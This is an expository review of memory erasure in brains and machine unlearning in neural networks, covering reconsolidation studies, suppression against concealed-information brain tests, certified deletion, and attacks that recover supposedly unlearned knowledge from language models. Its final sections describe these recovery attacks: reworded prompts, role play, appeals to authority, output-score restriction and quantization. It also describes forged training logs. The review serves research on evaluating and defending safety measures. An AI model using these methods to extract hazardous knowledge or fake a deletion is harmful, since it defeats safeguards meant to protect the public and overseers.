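There are two main explanations of Ribot's law. On standard consolidation theory, a new memory depends on the hippocampus, which links the parts of the experience stored across the cortex. Repeated reactivation gradually strengthens the direct connections within the cortex, until it can support the memory alone. *A Mathematical Model of Forgetting and Amnesia* expresses this as a sum. If r₁(t) is the strength of the hippocampal part of a memory of age t, and r₂(t) that of the cortical part, the total strength is

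r(t) = r₁(t) + r₂(t)

Destroying the hippocampus removes r₁ and leaves r₂. A memory formed yesterday is almost entirely lost, because consolidation has barely begun and r₂ is still close to zero. An older memory has had time to build up r₂, so more of it survives.

Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed multiple trace theory in 1997. They argued that detailed memories of particular events always need the hippocampus, however old they are. Each time someone recalls an event, the hippocampus stores another trace of it, so older memories tend to have more traces and are more likely to survive partial damage. General knowledge extracted from many events can become independent of the hippocampus.

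If the hippocampus is completely destroyed, standard theory predicts that old memories will survive with their details, while multiple trace theory predicts that only facts and the gist of events will. A patient who can still say where she went to school but cannot relive any particular day there fits the second theory better. *The Hippocampus Remains Activated over the Long Term* describes an older version of this idea, in which remote memories seem well preserved in amnesia because they have become more like general knowledge. The tests behind Ribot's law often cannot show which theory is right. Ketonis and colleagues note that people have usually encountered famous faces and news events many times, so they can remember them without recalling any one occasion.

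Lesion studies in animals should be more decisive, because the researcher chooses when the memory is formed and where the damage is done. In 1992, Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow found that damage to a rat's hippocampus disrupted a recent fear of a place but not an old one. The result greatly helped the standard theory gain acceptance. However, *Life, the Hippocampus, and Everything*, a neuroscientist's account of his research, reports that his laboratory never found a reliable effect of the memory's age in years of experiments. He concluded that if a kind of memory needs the hippocampus at first, it always will. One difference is that Kim and Fanselow gave their rats 15 shocks, more than his animal care committee would allow in a session.

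The chemicals researchers use to destroy the hippocampus can also set off seizures, which might harm memories stored elsewhere. In *Suppression of Neurotoxic Lesion-Induced Seizure Activity*, some rats received a drug to suppress the seizures. Hippocampal damage still impaired their learned fear of a place, and the loss was similar whether they had learned it one week or five weeks before surgery.

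In brains, fresh memories are usually easier to disrupt, although there are many exceptions. Expert knowledge is therefore likely to be harder to remove, because a person has typically held it for years and used it often. According to standard theory, much of it will have become independent of the hippocampus. According to multiple trace theory, the facts will also have become independent, but the events in which she learned them may have left many traces. Memory in networks does not have to show the same age effect. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* notes that simple models in which new memories overwrite old ones predict the reverse of Ribot's law. Some language models do lose older information more easily.

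### Propranolol and the fear response

Most attempts to weaken a specific memory in people follow the rodent experiments and try to disrupt reconsolidation after a reminder. The drugs used to block protein production in rats are too toxic to give to people, so researchers turned to propranolol, a common blood-pressure medicine that blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline.

In *Beyond extinction* (Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet, 2009), volunteers learned to associate a picture of a spider with an electric shock. The next day, some of them took propranolol and then saw the picture again as a reminder. On the third day, the researchers measured how strongly the volunteers blinked at a sudden loud noise, since people startle more when they are afraid. Volunteers who had received both propranolol and the reminder no longer startled more when they saw the picture, and further shocks did not bring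 the fear back. Those who had taken a placebo, or propranolol without a reminder, were still afraid.

But the volunteers who had lost the fear response still expected a shock when they saw the picture, and they knew as well as anyone else which picture was dangerous. The treatment had changed their emotional reaction but not their knowledge, so an interrogator could still learn the fact by asking them.

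Some later results were encouraging. In *An Abrupt Transformation of Phobic Behavior*, Soeter and Kindt (2015) gave people with a fear of spiders a single dose of propranolol after a brief encounter with a tarantula. Their avoidance of spiders fell sharply and stayed low for a year. Brunet and colleagues (2018) treated 60 adults with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) weekly for up to six weeks. Patients who took propranolol before recalling the trauma improved more than those who took a placebo.

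Other studies found no such benefit. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014) and Schroyens, Beckers and Kindt (2017) each failed to weaken a learned fear with propranolol, even though Kindt had led the original experiment. Chalkia and colleagues (2019) found that propranolol affected the expression of fear memory in humans only temporarily. In a trial with 66 PTSD patients, Roullet and colleagues (2021) found that recalling the trauma helped about as much with a placebo as with propranolol.

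Supporters of reconsolidation can reply that in the failed experiments the reminder did not make the memory changeable. That may be true, since a reminder that is too brief, too long or too predictable might not do so. But researchers have no accepted way to measure directly whether a memory in a living person has become changeable, so supporters can excuse almost any failure this way. Small studies also do little to distinguish a delicate effect from no effect.

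The drug-free method has had a similar history. Schiller and colleagues taught volunteers to associate coloured squares with mild shocks to the wrist, then started extinction training 10 minutes after a reminder. Guo and colleagues accept the result as memory erasure, but a registered replication by Chalkia and colleagues (2020) found no lasting reduction in fear. Guo and colleagues also describe six experiments with 84 healthy people in which magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex, 10 minutes after a reminder, reduced bodily fear responses and prevented them from returning.

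### Electroconvulsive therapy after a reminder

The best human evidence for removing facts selectively comes from a trial of electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). In *An electroconvulsive therapy procedure impairs reconsolidation of episodic memories in humans*, Kroes and colleagues (2014) recruited about forty patients already due to receive ECT for depression. The patients watched two slide shows, each telling an upsetting story. A week later, the researchers reminded them of one story, and some of the patients had ECT shortly afterwards. The next day, these patients remembered that story worse than the other one.

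Two features of the trial support the reconsolidation account. First, the patients had learned both stories and the seizure affected the whole brain, so the difference between the stories must come from the reminder. Second, the loss appeared only in patients tested a day after ECT, not in those tested soon after it. If ECT had merely left patients confused, the loss should have been clearest in the early test, whereas interference with restabilisation would take time to appear.

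It is less clear that ECT itself disrupted memory of the story. Patients have ECT under general anaesthesia, and Galarza Vallejo and colleagues (2019) found that an anaesthetic alone, given after a reminder, weakened people's memory of the emotional part of a similar story.

The trial also does not show that the story was gone. The patients took a single test a day after treatment, and much of the memory loss in earlier ECT studies reversed over months. The researchers did not test whether the patients relearned the story faster than people who had never seen it. In mice, stimulating the cells of a lost memory has sometimes brought it back, but Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan explain that doing this in a person would require gene therapy and optical fibres in the brain. Finally, the stories were a week old and had little to do with the rest of the patients' lives. A chemist's knowledge of a synthesis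 is tied to much else that she knows, so a single reminder might leave most of what she needs intact.

### Suppressing a memory on purpose

People can also try to forget deliberately. Michael Anderson and Collin Green introduced the standard experiment, called think/no-think, in 2001. Volunteers learn pairs of words until the first brings the second to mind. They then see some of the first words again. If the word is green, they think of its partner. If it is red, they keep looking at it but try to stop its partner from coming to mind. After around 10 to 16 attempts to suppress each red word's partner, they try to recall the second word of every pair. If they recall the suppressed words less often than words from pairs they learned but did not see during the middle phase, suppression seems to have caused some forgetting.

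In a meta-analysis of 25 studies, Stramaccia and colleagues (2021) found a small average effect of 0.28 standard deviations in healthy people and no reliable effect in people with conditions such as anxiety and depression. Some researchers, including Bulevich and colleagues (2006) in three experiments, have not found the effect at all. Supporters of the effect suggest that tired or unmotivated volunteers may not suppress memories as instructed.

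Suppression does not work immediately either. *Suppressing Unwanted Memories Reduces Their Unintended Influences* (Hu, Bergström and colleagues, 2017), a review partly by researchers who developed the method, describes an experiment in which volunteers reported after each attempt whether the unwanted word had come to mind. On the first attempt, 60% of the words did, and the rate fell steeply with practice. *Successfully controlling intrusive memories is harder when control must be sustained* (Van Schie and Anderson, 2017) adds that keeping a memory out for longer is more difficult.

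Researchers disagree about why suppressed words are harder to recall. Hu and colleagues argue that the prefrontal cortex inhibits activity in the hippocampus and in the sensory areas that would re-create the memory. A rival account is that volunteers come to associate the cue with a distracting thought, which then interferes with recall. To test these explanations, researchers flashed blurred pictures of objects and asked volunteers to identify them, without showing the original cue. People normally identify objects more easily if they have seen them before, but suppression reduced this advantage. The distracting thought should not interfere with this task, so the result favours inhibition. Another study found no such effect on memory for the visual form of words.

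The brain evidence is not fully consistent. In *Neural Correlates of Direct and Indirect Suppression of Autobiographical Memories*, volunteers recalled less of the personal memories they had suppressed, but brain scans did not show the expected prefrontal activity. The experiment may have had too few trials to detect it, or the volunteers may have avoided one memory by thinking of another.

### Hiding knowledge from a brain test

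A better test of suppression as a defence is whether people can conceal something from a researcher looking for it, since forgetting a few more word pairs than usual would do little to protect a secret. The usual method, the concealed information test, relies on the P300, a rise in electrical activity measured at the scalp that begins about 300 milliseconds after a person recognises something meaningful. If a thief stole a ring, the word "ring" should produce a larger P300 than "bracelet" or "wallet", even if the thief says nothing.

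Bergström, Anderson and colleagues (2013), in *Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests*, ran two experiments, each with 24 volunteers, who carried out an imaginary burglary on a computer and were then tested for details of it. The volunteers tried to remember the crime in one part of the test and to keep it out of mind in another. In a third part, they saw words unrelated to anything they had found. When reminders of the crime were as common as the unrelated words, the difference between the P300 brain responses to the two kinds of word fell from 0.48 standard deviations during remembering to 0.03 during suppression. When the reminders were rare, as they usually are in real tests, the difference fell from 1.03 to 0.48, so suppression only partly hid the memory. Averaged over several scoring methods, the test identified 22% more participants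 as guilty when they cooperated than when they suppressed the memory.

The researchers then gave everyone an ordinary memory test. Participants recalled suppressed objects no worse than objects that had not come up since the burglary, and if anything slightly better, perhaps because the words in the brain test had served as reminders. Suppression had hidden the knowledge from the brain test without making participants forget it, so they could still have revealed it if asked an hour later.

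In a second experiment, Hu, Bergström and colleagues (2015), in *Suppressing Unwanted Autobiographical Memories Reduces Their Automatic Influences*, had 52 volunteers steal a ring from a professor's mailbox and 26 others just sign their initials on a poster. Half of the thieves took the test normally, and half tried to suppress the memory. All the participants were promised $10 if the test found them innocent. In the thieves who took the test normally, the word "ring" produced a P300 1.76 microvolts larger than other words did. In the suppressors, the difference was 0.38 microvolts, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect of suppression was large, at 0.79 standard deviations.

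The innocent group is effectively a never-trained control, and two other measures still distinguished the suppressors from it. The first was a later, negative brain wave, which was stronger after "ring" than after other words in the suppressors but not reliably so in the innocent group, possibly because suppressing the memory takes effort. The second was how quickly people sorted sentences when statements about the theft shared a button with true statements. A positive score meant that someone associated the theft with the truth. Ordinary thieves scored 0.47, innocent people −0.45 and suppressors 0.13, so suppression had weakened the automatic association but left it well above the innocent group's level.

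People can also fool memory tests based on brain scans. *Evidence of memory from brain data*, a legal and scientific review, describes a program trained to detect from scans whether a person was looking at a familiar face. It was right 83% of the time when people answered correctly. In *Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns*, Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues (2015) tested 24 men on faces they had studied the day before. The men first answered honestly, then tried to fool the program. When they recognised a face, they concentrated on the lighting and other details of the photograph, and when a face was new, they thought about someone it resembled. The program's classifications became unreliable and were sometimes reversed, so that familiar faces were classified as new. An examiner who suspected the trick could learn as much from a consistent reversal as from correct classifications,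 and such a reversal would be possible only because the men still recognised the faces.

Examiners have responded with tests that are harder to beat. According to *The effect of mental countermeasures*, one newer P300 method has withstood several kinds of deliberate interference, though suppression still reduced the signal when Hu and colleagues used a version of it. *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes the effect of such countermeasures on well-designed tests as modest, and adds that people may be unable to suppress their response to general knowledge, such as their own name. A dangerous technical fact that an expert uses every week may be more like this general knowledge than like the memory of a recent theft, and so may also be hard to suppress.

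Beating one of these tests also protects less than it seems to. A concealed information test can show that someone recognises a detail, but only if the examiner already knows or guesses that detail. Someone trying to extract an unknown formula has no list of words to try, and would more likely question, bribe or threaten the person who knows it. None of these experiments tested whether suppression works against those methods.

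## Mathematical guarantees of deletion from a trained model

No test on a mouse or a person can prove that a memory is gone. Developers of neural networks can be sure of removing the forget set if they train a new model without it. This is usually too expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper procedures that provably give the same result, or almost the same.

### The strictest definition

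Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define exact deletion by comparing distributions of models. Suppose a developer trains many models on all the data and deletes one record from each, then trains the same number without that record. The deletion is exact if every kind of model is equally common in both groups. The definition doesn't require an altered model to have the same weights as one retrained without the forget set, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so even two runs on identical data give different models.

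Exact deletion is a much stricter standard than having two models answer alike. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not establish it. By definition, an exact deletion meets the standard of the never-trained control, so someone who questions the model, fine-tunes it or reads its weights can learn no more about the deleted data than they could from a model never trained on it.

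### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues also devised a way to delete data exactly without retraining everything. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Suppose a developer has a million records and chooses ten shards:

1. She divides the records at random into ten shards of 100,000.
2. She trains a separate model on each shard, and no information passes between the models.
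3. When a user asks for a prediction, all ten models vote and the most common answer wins.
4. When someone asks her to remove a record, she finds its shard, deletes the record and retrains that shard's model from scratch on the remaining 99,999.

The other nine models were not trained on the record, so they can stay as they are. The deletion takes about a tenth of the work of full retraining.

Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The developer feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves a copy of the weights before adding each one. Retraining can then start from the last copy made before the deleted record was added. This cuts the work by at most a third on average, and storing the copies takes extra space.

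With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs with the right label among the model's top five predictions fell by about 19 percentage points because each model was trained on too few examples of each category.

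Bourtoule and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy on another image task by starting from a model already trained on public data. But this allows exact deletion only of what the model learned after that initial training. A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, so pretraining would have to be sharded too. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls sharding impractical for a model already trained and deployed.

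### A topic in every shard

Sharding works well for one person's record because the record sits in one place. Suppose instead that a developer wants to remove K records scattered at random over S shards. A shard escapes retraining only if it contains none of them, which has probability (1 − 1/S)^K. With N records in total, the expected number that the developer must train on again is

E = N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

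With ten shards, removing one record means retraining on about 10% of the data. Removing ten records means retraining on about 65%, and removing thirty on about 96%. If the target is a topic such as enhancing viruses, and 1,000 documents discuss it, every shard almost certainly contains at least one of them. The developer then has to retrain all ten models, and sharding saves no work. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed advantage disappears once the number of deletions exceeds about three times the number of shards.

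They also suggest a partial remedy of grouping the records most likely to need deletion in a few small shards. In a simulation with users from three countries who asked for deletion at different rates, this reduced retraining and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. To do the same for a dangerous topic, a developer would have to choose the topic before training and find every document that discusses it. Any document the developer missed would end up in another shard, and its contents would remain after the deletion.

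### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning relaxes the strict definition by allowing a small difference with a proven limit. Let U be the model that the unlearning procedure produces and R a model trained without the forget set. Both are random. The procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ

Pr[R ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ T] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for rare outcomes where the ratio is larger. When both are zero, the two distributions are identical, so exact unlearning is a special case, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes.

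Suppose an investigator has a test for whether a model once saw the forget set, and the test wrongly flags 5% of models that never did. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, the test can flag at most e^0.1 × 5%, or about 5.5%, of the unlearned models, which makes it almost useless. T can be any set of models, including those that reveal a formula after an hour of fine-tuning. The certificate therefore covers relearning tests and, unlike any experiment, attacks that nobody has invented yet.

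To obtain a certificate, a developer typically moves the weights towards where retraining would have put them, then adds random noise to hide the remaining difference. To choose the right amount of noise, she must prove how large that difference could be. Many proofs assume that the loss is convex, or shaped like a bowl. Training then leads to the bottom of the bowl, and removing a few records moves the bottom only slightly.

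A language model's loss is not convex. It has many separate low points, and a small change in the data can lead training to a different one. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that do not assume convexity and finds that they rely on other assumptions. Some require a single best set of weights, which practical networks do not have. Others require a known limit on how sharply the gradient can change, which is hard to calculate for a modern network. Working from the forget set alone does not solve the problem, because the outcome then depends on the order of training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple linear model.

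### Differential privacy and groups of records

The inequalities come from differential privacy, a technique for limiting what a model can reveal about any one record. As *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains, differential privacy compares the results of training on two datasets that differ by one record, while certified unlearning compares an unlearned model with a retrained one.

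Differentially private training adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. When someone later asks for a deletion, the developer arguably has nothing left to do. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this shortcut because the record's small influence would remain. Setting ε, the bound on that influence, to zero would remove it, but the model could then learn nothing from its data.

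The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups. Removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing a second can change it by the same factor again, and so on. After k removals the limit is

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

A guarantee of ε per record therefore weakens to kε for k records. The table shows the effect for ε = 0.1, ignoring δ and using the investigator's test with its 5% false-alarm rate. The last column gives the tighter of the two inequalities' limits.

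| Records on the topic (k) | Guarantee for the group (kε) | Limit on the ratio (e^(kε)) | Most models the test could flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 14% |
| 30 | 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 | practically 100% |

For 30 documents, the guarantee allows a test that identifies 95% of the models trained on them, and for 1,000 it offers no useful protection. Delta grows even faster, to k·e^(kε)·δ for k documents in the version that Koloskova and colleagues use.

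A figure of 100 means that the mathematics can't rule out a leak of the topic, though one may not happen. Some weakening of this kind is unavoidable, because a useful model has to learn what many records have in common, such as a topic covered in 1,000 documents. Certified unlearning can avoid the multiplication by covering the whole forget set with one guarantee, but this requires more noise or extra training.

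### Certified deletion in deep networks

Koloskova and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require the loss to be convex or smooth. It first shrinks the weights, if necessary, to a fixed maximum size. It then fine-tunes the model on the retain set, limiting the size of each step and adding random noise to the weights after each one. The noise gradually obscures the starting weights, until a model originally trained on the forget set is hard to distinguish from one trained without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set then restores the accuracy lost in the noisy phase. In one run, accuracy fell almost to zero during that phase, but after about one more pass through the data it overtook that of a model retrained from scratch.

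The researchers tested this with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 on small image classifiers, deleting a random tenth of the data. Unlearning brought a network with about 20,000 weights to 50% accuracy in 23 passes through the data, while retraining took 30. In a larger network pretrained on public images, they trained and unlearned only the last few layers. On a task with 100 categories, unlearning reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. A differentially private version never got above 20%, even with a far weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

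These are real certificates for deep networks, but the savings are modest and the networks are tiny compared with language models. Size matters because every weight needs noise. The simplest certified method shrinks the weights and adds noise once. For the same ε and δ, the noise in each weight needs a standard deviation almost ten times the maximum norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). With 20,000 weights, the norm of the noise would be more than a thousand times that maximum. Spreading the noise over many steps reduces the amount needed, but Koloskova and colleagues still expect difficulty with very large models.

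*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) explains why one version of the noisy method can't guarantee a good model in fewer steps than retraining needs. This version's deletion guarantee holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If it also guaranteed a good model in fewer steps, a developer could start from random weights and get a good model faster than the fastest possible retraining, which is a contradiction. The measured savings are compatible with this limit because nobody guaranteed them in advance. The paper adds that the definition of certified unlearning doesn't require a deletion guarantee this broad, so a narrower one might avoid the problem.

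Other proofs cover more familiar methods in simpler settings. For example, *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) analyses gradient ascent in two-layer networks.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) provides the best evidence that certificates make a practical difference. In each run, the auditor includes a random half of a set of data batches in training, and the unlearning algorithm then removes them. The auditor examines the final model and guesses which batches it was trained on, skipping the uncertain ones. If the guesses are right more often than chance allows, the auditor can calculate a lower bound on the true ε.

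On image and text data, this minimum was very small for two certified methods. It often exceeded 50 or 60 for methods without a proof, including gradient ascent and ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. A small minimum doesn't prove that a certificate is correct, because a better audit might raise it. If the minimum is large, the deletion left a detectable trace, though this may only be the unnaturally low probability that gradient ascent can give the forget text.

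A certificate for the new model also doesn't protect the deleted records from someone who kept the old model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues mention attacks that reconstruct those records by comparing the two models.

### Deleting data and deleting knowledge

All these guarantees concern training records, but someone worried about dangerous knowledge wants to remove what a model learned from them. Suppose a developer deletes a paper describing a synthesis and retrains from scratch, which meets the strictest definition of deletion. The new model can still learn the method if a review article in the retain set summarises it. It may also rebuild the missing steps from harmless knowledge, the risk that Barez and colleagues raised, or look them up if it has access to a search engine.

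Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, consider this a fundamental flaw in using a retrained model as the standard. They cite generative models that reproduced copyrighted content although nobody had explicitly trained them on it. Xu and colleagues add that a developer often cannot tell which records taught a language model a given fact, so a conveniently assembled forget set may omit some.

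The guarantees do hold, and they may be enough for privacy law. A person who withdraws her medical file has a claim over the file, but it is less clear that she has one over what someone could infer without it. Barez and colleagues therefore consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, and controlling capabilities a much harder one.

A developer worried about weapons could enlarge the forget set to include everything from which a model might infer the dangerous facts. The guarantee would then come closer to covering the knowledge itself. But the set would include much ordinary science, and a model trained without it would be worse at legitimate chemistry and biology.

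Alkhatib and colleagues would rather guarantee a model's outputs than its similarity to a retrained model. They prefer a model that trained on someone's data but is certified not to reveal it over one that never saw the data but might reveal it anyway. A developer would measure the model's behaviour on a sample of inputs and use the results to keep the probability of a forbidden output below a chosen level. This guarantee directly covers what users care about, and it doesn't require a retrained model for comparison.

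The guarantee has two weaknesses as a defence against extraction. Its basic form holds only if later inputs are statistically similar to those in the sample, and an attacker looks for inputs that are not. The information may also remain in the weights, merely suppressed, and the developer's certification does not cover a model that someone has since fine-tuned.

Alkhatib and colleagues also argue that a model's closeness to a retrained model cannot be used to predict its outputs, because a tiny change in weights can greatly change behaviour. This is a fair objection to measuring the distance between two sets of weights, but it is less convincing against the (ε, δ) definition, where T can be the set of models that reveal a particular secret. The certificate then limits how much more often unlearned models reveal the secret than retrained ones do, but it does not limit how often retrained models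 reveal it.

### Verifying a deletion

A user who asks a company to delete her data usually has to trust that it did. Examining the model's final weights cannot confirm it. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that different datasets can produce the same weights, and that repeated training on one dataset can produce different weights. Exact deletion is a property of the procedure that produced the model, which cannot be determined from the weights alone.

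The company could publish a training log that lists the data used at each step and the resulting change in the weights. Alkhatib and colleagues describe research showing that a dishonest company can forge a log that leaves out the deleted record but arrives at the same weights as training that included it. Users could also plant unusual examples in their data and check whether the model still reacts to them after the deletion, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest company can cheat this test too.

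Bourtoule and colleagues assume the provider is honest and suggest that companies release their code or let a regulator inspect it. With SISA, an inspector who finds the code correct can conclude that a deleted record no longer influences the model, if they also know that the company ran this code on the data it claims to have used. Trusted outsiders could check that too, but Alkhatib and colleagues object that this adds complications.

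In the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, the auditor runs the training and unlearning herself, so she can expose a bad algorithm without trusting anyone's log. But she has to repeat the whole process many times, which is practical for a small network but not for a large language model. The audit also tests the algorithm in general, so she can't tell whether a company applied it to the model it released.

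Forgery matters more when a government makes deletion a condition of publishing a model's weights, because the developer then has a reason to claim a deletion she never carried out. A developer who removes dangerous knowledge for her own reasons gains nothing by faking it.

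## Recovery tests on language models after unlearning

Certified deletion does not yet extend to large language models, so developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge from these models use methods without proof of deletion. Other researchers test those methods by trying to recover the knowledge. Most of the tests below involve three methods or close variants of them.

### Three unlearning methods

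All three methods fine-tune the model with an unusual loss. The simplest, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = −L_forget + α·L_retain

Here α controls how strongly training protects everything else, and setting it to zero gives plain gradient ascent. Like gradient ascent, the method has no natural stopping point.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, slows down by itself. It compares π_θ(x), the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set text x, with π_ref(x), the probability it gave before unlearning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write the loss as

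L_NPO = −(2/β)·E[log σ(−β·log(π_θ(x)/π_ref(x)))]

Here E is the average over the forget set, β is a positive constant that the developer chooses, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If r stands for the ratio π_θ(x)/π_ref(x), the loss for one text simplifies to

(2/β)·log(1 + r^β)

As the text becomes less probable, r shrinks and the loss falls toward zero, its lower bound. Each step is the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and the two methods agree. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made each word of a 100-word passage about a fifth less probable. The whole passage is then about ten billion times less probable, and the factor has dropped to 0.18.

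RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's internal activity. At a chosen layer, each word t of a text produces a list of numbers, its activation h(t). The developer picks a random direction u, keeps it fixed, and trains the model with the loss

L_RMU = E_forget[Σ_t ‖h(t) − c·u‖²] + α·E_retain[Σ_t ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²]

The first term is smallest when every word of a hazardous text produces the same activation, c·u, where c sets the activation's size. Later layers then receive almost no information they can use to answer. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to h₀(t), their values before unlearning.

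None of these formulas measures whether the information is still in the weights. The loss falls when training changes the model's outputs or activations, even if the information remains.

### WMDP and the scores of 2024

Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 together with WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and a smaller set on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

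Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the publicly released RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights. The original model answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly and the RMU version 29.9%. The score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. NPO lowered the biology score to 29.5%, but it also lowered the MMLU score by six points.

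These figures are old, and Zephyr-7B was a small model even then, but they show why unlearning looked promising as a safety measure. As measured by the test, RMU had removed almost nine-tenths of the model's advantage over guessing on hazardous biology while barely changing its general ability. The gap on the cybersecurity questions was much smaller, so Łucki and colleagues concentrated on biology.

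### Recovery with questions alone

Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that RMU resisted many automated prompt attacks, but that handwritten prompts succeeded.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, have since run a more systematic test in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to remove two of the authors, who account for 40 questions. Two of the six methods they compared change only the prompt, not the weights. Those two worked poorly once the forget set grew, so the researchers attacked only the other four: RMU, NPO and two variants of NPO, SimNPO and AltPO.

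Most of these four methods had worked by the usual measures. One measure, Forget Quality, compares a model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model trained only on the retained authors, and a value near 1 means the two behave alike. NPO and AltPO scored 0.919, SimNPO 0.999 and RMU 0.765.

A second language model then reworded the 40 questions in eight styles, including role play and appeals to authority, and rewrote the attempts that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak. With NPO, 72.8% of replies leaked, and with RMU 84.3% did, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) interprets the result as showing that knowledge can appear forgotten but still be recoverable.

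These percentages probably overstate how much knowledge the models retained. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and disagreed with the judge's scores for three. In one of these, the model said that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The right answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave the reply 0.739, perhaps because the two answers have the same sentence structure. The team points out that the judge's scores correlate strongly (0.924) with a measure of shared wording, but that measure would also score a reply like this one too high. The judge also made the opposite error, giving 0.190 to a reply that plainly revealed the target fact.

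Some of the answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The model answered Kuwait City, but a model that had never encountered him might give the same answer. Gupta and colleagues compare the attacked models with the unprotected one but not with a model trained without the two authors. Running the same attacks on such a model would show how many of the leaks come from guesswork and the judge's mistakes. The number may be large, since the attacker could keep rewording a question until a reply passed.

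Guessing can't explain every leak, so at least some of the information had survived in models that scored above 0.9 for forgetting. One model correctly named the Prix Goncourt as the author's award, and another reproduced a long sentence about the second author's parents word for word.

The form of the question strongly affected leakage. Multiple-choice versions produced the fewest leaks, between 45% and 70%, while system-style instructions and appeals to authority produced between 82.5% and 90%. A low score on a multiple-choice test such as WMDP may therefore understate what a model would reveal in open conversation. Simply translating the questions into seven other languages produced only 33 leaks in 1,116 attempts. However, the researchers measured leakage differently for the translations and had not checked the threshold for that measure against human judgement.

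Indirect questions can also recover more unlearned knowledge than direct ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares questions about a single fact, such as the city where an author was born, with questions that require a chain of facts, such as the continent where the author was born. For five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, the attacks recovered more with the chained questions in most of the models tested, without giving the models any new knowledge.

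### Output scores, compression and edits to the network

An attacker who can see a model's scores for every possible next word can use more than the word it outputs. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of this kind on private details such as postcodes. One model unlearned with a form of gradient ascent produced nonsense when asked for a postcode, so it received a perfect score for forgetting. The researchers then considered only outputs that could belong to an answer of the right type, and recovered much of the information. In one case, only 3% still counted as forgotten. Because restricting the outputs also makes guessing easier, the paper includes a "gold-standard" unlearned model for comparison.

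An attacker with a copy of the weights can also recover knowledge without any training. People often compress open-weight models to run them on cheaper hardware. One form of compression, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values, such as 16 for four-bit rounding. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning by accident. Methods that protect the retain set tend to change each weight only slightly, so the old and new values can round to the same number. Models unlearned with such methods kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after four-bit rounding. Rounding adds no new knowledge, so the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

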